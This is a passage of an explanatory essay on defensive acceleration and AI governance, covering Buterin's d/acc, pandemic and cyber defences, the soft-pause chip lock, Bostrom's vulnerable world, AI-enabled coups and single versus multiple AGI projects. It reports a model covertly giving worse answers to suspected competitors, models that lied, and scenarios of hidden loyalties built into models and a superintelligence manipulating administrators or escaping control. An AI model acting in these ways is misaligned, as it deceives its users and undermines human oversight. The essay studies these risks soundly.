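| Physical | Local supplies, satellite internet | Modern life depends on long supply chains |
| Biological | Clean air, early detection, fast vaccines | Nobody can update a human body like software |
| Cyber | Secure hardware, verified software | One unrepaired flaw may be enough for an attacker |
| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets | People disagree about who the attacker is |

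The balance can also change over time within one field. Suppose an AI finds 90 of the 100 serious flaws in a program. If the developer uses it to fix those flaws before release, an attacker who later uses the same AI may find nothing. If millions of people already use the program, the attacker and the developer find the same flaws at the same time, and the attacker can exploit them while users wait for repairs. An AI that finds flaws could therefore help attackers for several years and defenders after that.

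Advances in mathematics can help both attackers and defenders. In October 2026 Buterin warned that AI-assisted mathematics might break the signature method behind most cryptocurrency wallets before quantum computers do, according to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026). He also expects AI to weaken lattice cryptography, which many of the planned replacements depend on. But AI that is good at mathematics could also make it easier to prove that software is secure. Buterin advised people not to rush their money into new wallets, because he had lost more money to botched moves than to hackers.

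This makes it hard to decide which technologies to speed up. Nielsen points out that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that some cases are ambiguous but thinks the clear ones are enough to start with.

### Cleaner air and earlier warnings

Biological attacks are one of the main fears about misuse of AI. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin noted that someone could already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days, and that it might be impossible to trace whoever released a virus. An air filter works even if nobody knows who made the virus or what it is.

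A standard formula gives the chance that a person who shares a room with one infected person catches an airborne disease:

P = 1 − e^(−qpt/Q)

where q is the number of infectious doses the infected person breathes out per hour, p the volume of air each person breathes per hour, t the time in hours and Q the volume of clean air supplied per hour. Take a classroom of 200 cubic metres, with q = 25, p = 0.5 cubic metres and a six-hour school day. If clean air replaces the room's volume twice an hour, each child has about a 17% chance of infection. At six times an hour the chance falls to 6%, so in a class with 24 other children the number of new infections falls from about four to between one and two.

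The evidence from real buildings is encouraging but limited. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared 169 primary schools in Georgia in late 2020. Covid was 35% less common in schools that had only increased their supply of fresh air, and 48% less common in schools that had also filtered the air, than in schools that had done neither. The schools chose these measures themselves, so other precautions may explain part of the difference. Buterin also supports research on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment, far-UVC reduced live bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by 98%, but this result does not show how many infections it would prevent in an office.

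Schools, employers and landlords would have to install this equipment. They could plug in portable filters within weeks, but rebuilding the ventilation in a country's buildings would probably take decades. The landlord pays while the tenants and everyone they meet benefit, so many landlords will wait until the law requires it.

Early detection needs fewer people to act, because one sewage plant can cover hundreds of thousands of residents. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before it had paralysed anyone there, and health officials offered vaccinations to all children in the city aged one to nine. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks, so an alarm three weeks earlier leaves officials with 1/128 as many cases. However, laboratories found polio because they were looking for it, and detecting an unknown virus is harder. Early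 warnings also help only if officials act on them.

The measures also work better together. Suppose each infected person would infect four others, filters prevent half of these infections, and 60% of infected people stay at home and infect nobody. Each case then leads to 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that is stopped in a similar way, without anyone having to impose a lockdown. He also hopes that vaccines could reach people within a month of an outbreak, although the first widely used Covid vaccines took most of a year. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would not stop a disease that spreads through food or water, so officials would have to rely on early detection and vaccines.

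### Software that comes with a proof

Formal verification comes closest to a guarantee of any cyber defence in Buterin's programme. Programmers write a precise description of what a program must do, then construct a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the code always does it. Ordinary testing can't achieve this because there are usually too many possible inputs to try. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

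Verification can remove whole classes of flaws that an AI agent might use to break into a computer. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core whose Australian developers completed the main proof in 2009. In later American military tests, professional hackers started with control of one part of a drone helicopter's computer but could not reach the flight controls, which seL4 kept separate.

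The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Verification has therefore spread mainly in small, critical pieces of software. Firefox has used verified encryption code since 2017, which users received in a routine automatic update. Factories and hospitals that use old equipment can't protect themselves so easily. If AI greatly reduces the work needed for proofs, developers could verify far more software, but equipment owners would still have to install it.

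A proof also depends on its assumptions. It does not cover a faulty chip or an employee who gives away a password. If mathematicians break an encryption method, even code that implements it perfectly is no longer secure. Developers also need defences that limit the damage, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Buterin notes that over about ten years, many applications moved into web browsers, which sandbox them automatically. That is quick for such a large change, but slow compared with recent progress in AI.

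### Making people pay for harm

Of the criticisms of his first essay, Buterin found the one based on these timetables most convincing. Critics argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may not be time to build enough defences, so governments must also slow down dangerous work. Buterin proposed two measures for that situation.

The first is liability, which lets victims sue whoever failed to prevent the harm. Buterin would like users to bear much of it, because they decide what to do with an AI and because this would encourage developers to sell tools that stay under their users' control. He accepts that some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, so companies that develop or offer AI should be liable too. More unusually, he would consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI used it to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories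 and cloud companies a strong reason to install the defences described above.

Liability can work without officials predicting which technology will be dangerous, but it is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $5 billion could spend $20 million to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society $100 million on average. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would save it only $5 million. The company therefore has no financial reason to take the precaution. Compulsory insurance could help, but no court can award damages after human extinction. Buterin adds that liability rarely applies to armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

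### The soft pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. His "soft pause" would apply to industrial hardware in data centres but not to people's laptops and phones.

Manufacturers would fit each industrial AI chip with a secure component that would need three digital signatures every week to keep the chip running. Three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each publish one signature. If any body withheld its signature, all the chips would stop at the end of the current week, including any used by armies. The same signatures would serve every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running.

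Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth in the computing power used for frontier training runs. At that rate, a tenfold cut in computing power would set developers back about 17 months, and a hundredfold cut almost three years, though they would keep any better training methods discovered in the meantime. The cut would also stop most of the models that people already use, so "soft" understates the disruption to, for example, a hospital that relies on AI in the cloud. A pause based on inference-only chips would leave those models running.

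Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop the chips, which makes it hard to keep them running improperly. If each body independently had a 2% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as political pressure, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6% a year. If two signatures were enough to keep the chips running, that chance would fall to about 0.1%, but one body with good evidence of danger could no longer stop them by itself.

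The plan depends on international coordination, which decentralised defence was meant to make less necessary. Governments would have to agree on the three bodies, require the lock in every industrial chip and allow random inspections. Exempting even some of a country's chips could give it a decisive advantage. If a third of China's 15% share of the largest known clusters lacked the lock and all other chips had it, a pause would leave China with 5% of the original computing power and everyone else with none.

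Companies are unlikely to solve this by themselves. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) notes that OpenAI says in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Buterin accepts the need for cooperation, and prefers limits that apply equally to everyone over an American attempt to win the race and then impose terms on China. His three bodies would have less power than a world AI authority, because they could not read anyone's code or choose who may train a model, but they could still shut down much of the world's AI.

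The mechanism for a soft pause also has to be in place before anyone needs it. Chips already in use lack the necessary component, and replacing them would take years. If AGI is three years away, governments would have to start almost immediately. Buterin calls both of his measures temporary because he expects laptops to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do within about five years of the supercomputer doing it.

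### How his view changed in 2026

In March 2026 Buterin disagreed with Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt the construction of AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that Buterin preferred the ability to cut computing power by 90–99%, and worried that restrictions could harm smaller, decentralised data centres. The Israeli news site Srugim reports that he has also suggested agreeing in advance on triggers for a temporary halt, such as a pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI. The first two triggers could come too late, because a halt that starts after a pandemic has begun can't prevent it.

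By November he was more supportive of slowing data centre construction. After voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, he wrote that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". According to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026), he argues that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what larger ones could do in two, so society would lose little by waiting and could use the time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also argues that other obstacles hold back science, so slowing AI by a year would delay discoveries by much less than a year.

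If the argument is right, a slowdown would require little sacrifice, but there is also a limit to what it could achieve. Two years would be enough to install filters in many schools and repair a lot of important software, but not to replace most buildings' ventilation or most old industrial computers.

### Too late and short of money

According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI capabilities must improve more slowly so that work on prevention can catch up. He estimated that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, defenders should start with measures they can finish in months. The delay before open models catch up with closed ones gives defenders some time, but does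 not protect them from the closed models themselves.

Even with more time, defensive technology would be hard to fund. Safety is largely a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen complains that Buterin does not explain how to change the market. Nielsen points out that the makers of Covid vaccines received almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

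Buterin's answer is to find better ways of funding public goods. One is quadratic funding, in which a shared pool tops up private donations according to

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + ... + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give a project $1 each, it receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the project receives only $100. This rewards wide support, but like quadratic voting it fails if one person can pose as many. Buterin acknowledges that it can also become a popularity contest, in which little-known software that everyone depends on gets nothing. He has since proposed "deep funding", in which jurors judge how much one project contributed to another's success, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of projects.

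These methods are ways to divide money, but someone still has to provide it. So far, supporters of defensive technology have relied heavily on donors and investors. 80,000 Hours reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First created a programme for defensive companies after Buterin's first essay. Balvi, which has funded research on clean air and vaccines, got its money from a windfall in a joke cryptocurrency. Governments would be a more dependable source. They could buy air filters for public buildings and pay to verify widely used software, but this would give officials some of the power to choose technologies, a power Buterin wants to keep decentralised.

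### An attacker smarter than the defenders

Buterin matches each way an AI might take over with a defence: cyber defence against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague, and information defence against manipulation. This is a reasonable plan against criminals and AI systems of roughly human ability. But a misaligned superintelligence could look for a method nobody had anticipated, or persuade an administrator to open a system it could not hack.

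Nielsen raises the related possibility of a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could threaten civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. It would not require superintelligence. If no defence against it were possible, people would be safe only if nobody discovered it. Nielsen thinks d/acc makes sense if no such recipes exist, but is only a good start if they do. Buterin's favourite precedents, such as the reduction of smog and the recovery of the ozone layer, don't show that d/acc would be enough, because people had decades to notice those problems and repair the damage.

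Defences could still make a takeover slower and harder, and Buterin hopes that a cut in computing power would also weaken a hostile AI. In the longer term, he wants to connect people closely with AI, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces, so that humans remain part of any superintelligence. This idea is much more speculative than defences such as air filters. Until someone shows that it works, d/acc cannot replace research on making AI do what its developers intend.

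### Verdon's case for speeding up everything

Guillaume Verdon thinks Buterin is too cautious. Verdon is a former quantum computing engineer at Google who promotes e/acc under the name Based Beff Jezos, and he heads the AI chip company Extropic. In a March 2026 podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the two men debated whether anyone can steer technological progress, and whether AI is more dangerous when it advances quickly or when a few people control it.

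Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) asks in its title whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American constitutional right to own guns. Its main argument is that restrictions on AI burden governments and large companies least, and so leave the most powerful systems with the people citizens most need protection from, whereas rivals can keep each other in check if everyone can build and own AI without asking permission. Verdon would profit from faster AI development, but that does not make the argument wrong.

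Buterin shares part of this fear. According to Particle News' *Vitalik Buterin breaks with Future of Life Institute over AI lobbying*, he distanced himself from the institute when it turned to political campaigning. It had received about $500 million from his donation of cryptocurrency. He worried that large lobbying campaigns could lead to bans on open-source AI and entrench one favoured provider. Verdon's supporters can also use Nielsen's point about classification against d/acc, because whoever decides which technologies count as defensive gains power over everyone else's research.

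But Buterin doubts that competition will keep the rivals equal. He tried to maintain a balance among competing groups within Ethereum and found it unstable. He also expects an AI that can improve itself to pull ahead faster than a company can. Nielsen agrees, because one company often takes most of the market in information businesses.

Faster AI progress can make monopoly more likely. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every four months, they are about 2.8 times as capable. Acceleration therefore helps prevent monopoly only if followers also catch up sooner, for example because the leader publishes its weights or its methods leak.

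## Whether AI is safer in few hands or many

Buterin and Verdon disagree about how fast AI should advance, but both fear a single company or government controlling it. People who worry mainly about terrorists or careless developers want as few people as possible to have dangerous systems. Both concerns are supported by good arguments, and the choice between them depends on how large each risk is, which nobody has measured.

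### More holders, more chances of disaster

Suppose n companies, states or people each hold an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Each has the same probability p of causing one in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.1%, which is purely an illustration.

| Holders | Chance of catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
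|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

If one holder of advanced AI would cause a catastrophe about once in a thousand years, a thousand such holders would probably cause one within a year. Even if each holder became half as dangerous, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would still be over 99%.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

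In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs are much harder to make, and only nine states have them. If any bright student could build one, governments could neither keep the method secret nor confiscate all the glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

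Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and states also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

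AI could itself be a black ball, or it could help someone find one. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes a future in which individuals have far more computing power and unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI. Many people could then build unsafe AGI before anyone had built a safe version.

Bostrom considers four remedies. Restricting a dangerous technology would keep the number of actors who have it (n) small. Changing people's motives would lower the chance that each would misuse it (p), but he estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a few such people would often be enough to cause it. Much better policing would catch people before they could act. Strong global governance would restrain states and make all of them police their own territory.

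Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour to officers, who can send police or a drone. At $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. The system would take years to build, but a new danger might leave only days to respond, so governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that even an unused system would make oppression more likely.

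Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build the Panopticon. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if the wrong ideology or interest group captured it, people might never again be allowed to try anything better. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, extreme surveillance would create a risk of tyranny to remove a much smaller danger.

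Bostrom also shows why keeping the number of actors small may not be enough. He imagines a Cold War in which only the superpower that struck first would survive. Fear of the other would be enough to make either government attack, even without unusual motives. Similarly, limiting advanced AI to two states could leave both with a strong reason to race or to sabotage each other.

### What a single controller could do

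The formula gives the lowest risk when n = 1, but it assumes that a holder without rivals is no more dangerous than one among many. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader with enough capable AI would not need such people. Forethought describes three ways this could happen:

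- A president or general could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him or her.
- The head of an AI company could order its AI workers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on until it reached systems used by the army.
- A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves, and use them to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a takeover.

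People plotting a coup would not have to control the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

These scenarios require AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it. Having several developers reduces the danger but does not remove it, because one president might command the systems they all supply. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several providers and that rules prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

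People could also lose their influence without a coup. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that power is widely distributed today because economies and states need human work and consent. If AI can do the work, strikes lose their force, and voting and consumer choice may become weaker checks too. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content, and countries that live off oil already have a version of this problem.

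*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power that controlling AGI would bring. Keeping AI in few hands could also make people more likely to lose control of it. A LessWrong comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check. An AI with its own goals would then have a good opportunity to pursue them.

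A controller with good intentions can still make mistakes. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected, and the company reversed the policy. The researchers could put pressure on Anthropic partly because they could take their work to its competitors. A monopolist could more easily have ignored them and might have hidden the policy for longer.

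*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated control is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain how a controller's influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. The work on coups offers an explanation, since the new ruler would have replaced the people who could have refused.

Experts do not clearly rate one danger above the other. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 of them about 24 risks from AI. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and concentration of power an 18% chance. With practical precautions, the figures fell to 12% and 11%. The difference between the two risks is well within the study's margin of error. The survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these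 figures do not estimate the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

### Changing one number

The calculation assumes that holders act independently, have equally capable AI, are equally dangerous however many of them there are, and never stop one another. The table shows the yearly risk when one of these assumptions changes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | 1 holder | 10 holders | 1,000 holders |
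|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| A holder without rivals has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe | 2.0% | 1.0% | 63% |
| Other holders stop 95% of catastrophes | 0.1% | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Only ten holders have the best AI; the rest are 100 times less dangerous | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| All holders share the same flaw and fail together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Raising the lone holder's annual probability of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 2% reverses the conclusion, because one holder is then twice as dangerous as ten. The break-even point is about 1%. But a thousand holders would be as dangerous as a monopolist with a 63% annual probability, so the reversal doesn't justify spreading the technology that widely. Someone who fears both tyranny and terrorism could reasonably want several holders and still oppose releasing the most dangerous models to everyone.

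Many holders can also be safer than one if they can defend against each other. Ten holders are safer than one only if the others stop more than 90% of catastrophes, and a thousand only if they stop more than 99.9%. Stopping that many is more plausible for some cyberattacks than for an engineered virus, so the best number of holders depends on the offence-defence balance and may differ from one danger to another.

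The least realistic assumption is that all holders are equally capable. A criminal with last year's open-weight model is less dangerous than a state with a secret model and 100,000 chips to run it on. If each of the other 990 holders is only a hundredth as dangerous as each of the ten leaders, together they only about double the total risk. This holds only while the gap lasts. Once ordinary models can help someone start a pandemic, the existence of better ones matters little.

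Holders are not fully independent either. Developers use similar training methods, so the same hidden flaw could appear in all their models. Adding another developer would then add little risk but also little protection, because the models meant to help stop a rogue AI might fail in the same way. Competition also links developers, since each new one may make the others hurry. If so, every holder becomes more dangerous as n grows, and the simple formula underestimates the risk.

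### One Western project or several?

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their leading AI efforts into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how this would affect racing, security and power.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies. However, regulation might reduce racing too, and companies also compete to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could give the United States a bigger lead and more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond with its own merger, and American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow down.

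A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could count on more government help, but would also be a more attractive target. A critic in the online discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* offered some invented numbers. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights and a 33% chance against each of three smaller projects, they have a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of stealing from at least one of the three. Three projects would be safer only if the chance against each were below about 21%.

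Merging would more clearly concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to the public. It would also probably work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. Forethought also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Readers who think that danger is much greater, and that one project would handle it better, could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour a merger.

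Much of the online discussion was about whether one bad project could ruin the outcome for everyone or one good project could save it. The critic compared each new project to another draw from Bostrom's urn, and argued that a single misaligned AI could be enough for disaster. One author replied that a single responsible developer might find a way to make AI safe and share it, or prove to everyone that the usual training methods were dangerous.

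If each of five projects independently had a 40% chance of building safe AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92% (1 − 0.6⁵) and the chance that all five succeeded would be 1% (0.4⁵), compared with 40% for a single project. Five projects are therefore much safer than one if a single success protects everybody, but much more dangerous if a single failure is fatal.

The author expected the good apple to matter more for the next few years, but thought this could change once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The critic was less hopeful because companies had shared little safety research that was directly useful in products. After companies released models that blatantly lied and people used them anyway, the author agreed that consumer pressure seemed to have weakened. He still thought two projects were probably better than one or six.

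### Several developers under common rules

Forethought would rather improve both options than campaign for either. If there are several developers, they could be required to get permission from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. A body that can only refuse permission does not own a powerful model, so it is less able to seize power than a company or government that does, though the critic would still call this centralisation because one body decides who may train what.

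Common rules also make developers more likely to make the same mistakes. If one regulator uses the same faulty test for every company, all of them may release models with the same defect. The regulator could instead set minimum requirements and let evaluators use different tests. Two evaluators who each miss 10% of dangerous models would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, and more if they used similar methods.

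Another of Forethought's proposals would limit how far the leader can get ahead. The leading developer would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If developers use five times as much compute each year and better methods make each unit three times as useful, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Rivals would then be about ten months behind. The proposal would make a monopoly harder to establish, but it would also give spies more places to steal from, so every buyer would need good security.

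### Dividing control within one project

If governments choose a single project, they can limit what it does. Forethought suggests that it might carry out only safety tests and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best ones with several private companies, which could adapt them and sell access to them.

Governments could also divide the authority to use the most powerful models, as in the proposals for a joint laboratory. Suppose three bodies must all approve a use, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an abusive one. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1%. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good request, together they will block about 27% of good requests. The protection disappears if one president can appoint or dismiss all three.

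Forethought has not seen a plan for a single project that it considers nearly robust enough, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful. Competing companies have to offer good products to survive, whereas a monopolist does so only as long as the rules require it. Windows on Theory doubts that centralised means can bring about a decentralised future, and compares the idea to violent revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any monopoly that is presented as temporary.

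### Ostrom's overlapping authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how people manage resources that anyone could ruin by taking too much. She found communities that had managed them for generations without relying entirely on private owners or a strong government, though many experts assumed that one or the other was necessary. In one Swiss village, for example, farmers could graze only as many cows on the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could check this by counting.

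Larger resources often had polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities each have some independence. In the mid-twentieth century, water users near Los Angeles were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was seeping in. No single body ran the whole system. The users negotiated limits, a court enforced them, and an official published how much each user pumped. Public water districts paid for fresh water to hold back the sea.

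In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. AI meets few of them well.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly: frontier developers and large clusters are few, but anyone may hold public weights |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Partly: hospitals and banks can set their own rules, but a catastrophe would harm people who gained nothing |
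| People affected by the rules can help change them | Rarely: most public consultations only advise |
| Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves | Barely: developers still control most of the evidence |
| Penalties start small and increase | Possible for minor breaches, useless after an irreversible disaster |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Sometimes within a country, not between the United States and China |
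| Governments let users organise themselves | Partly: companies may write joint standards, but antitrust law can prevent agreements to slow down |
| Smaller bodies fit into larger ones | Partly: national testing institutes cooperate, but no body above them can stop a training run |

The most promising similarity to the cases Ostrom studied is the small number of frontier developers. They know each other, expect to keep dealing with each other, and can see some of what the others do. But each of her main cases was within one country and involved at most about 15,000 people, who depended on the resource for much of their income. Billions of people would bear the risks of advanced AI, and most of them have no say in decisions about it.

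Ostrom's communities could also learn from failure, because wells turned salty gradually and people could see the damage and change their rules before they ran out of water. An AI catastrophe might give no such warning, and a developer that takes too much risk may gain a large advantage before anyone else notices. Polycentric governance therefore suits recurring, limited harms such as fraud or bad medical advice much better than it suits the first test of a system that might escape control.

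*The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes the writer Alex Chalmers, who proposes a similar division. He would leave most questions about how people use AI to bodies with the relevant knowledge, such as professional associations, universities and open-source communities. States would handle the security of frontier weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, working together where necessary. Chalmers accepts that this would not end the concentration of frontier development, but thinks it would make AI companies answer to many institutions, which are harder to capture than one regulator. For example, a medical association could stop doctors from using an unsafe model, but a government would still be needed to stop the company from training a more dangerous one.
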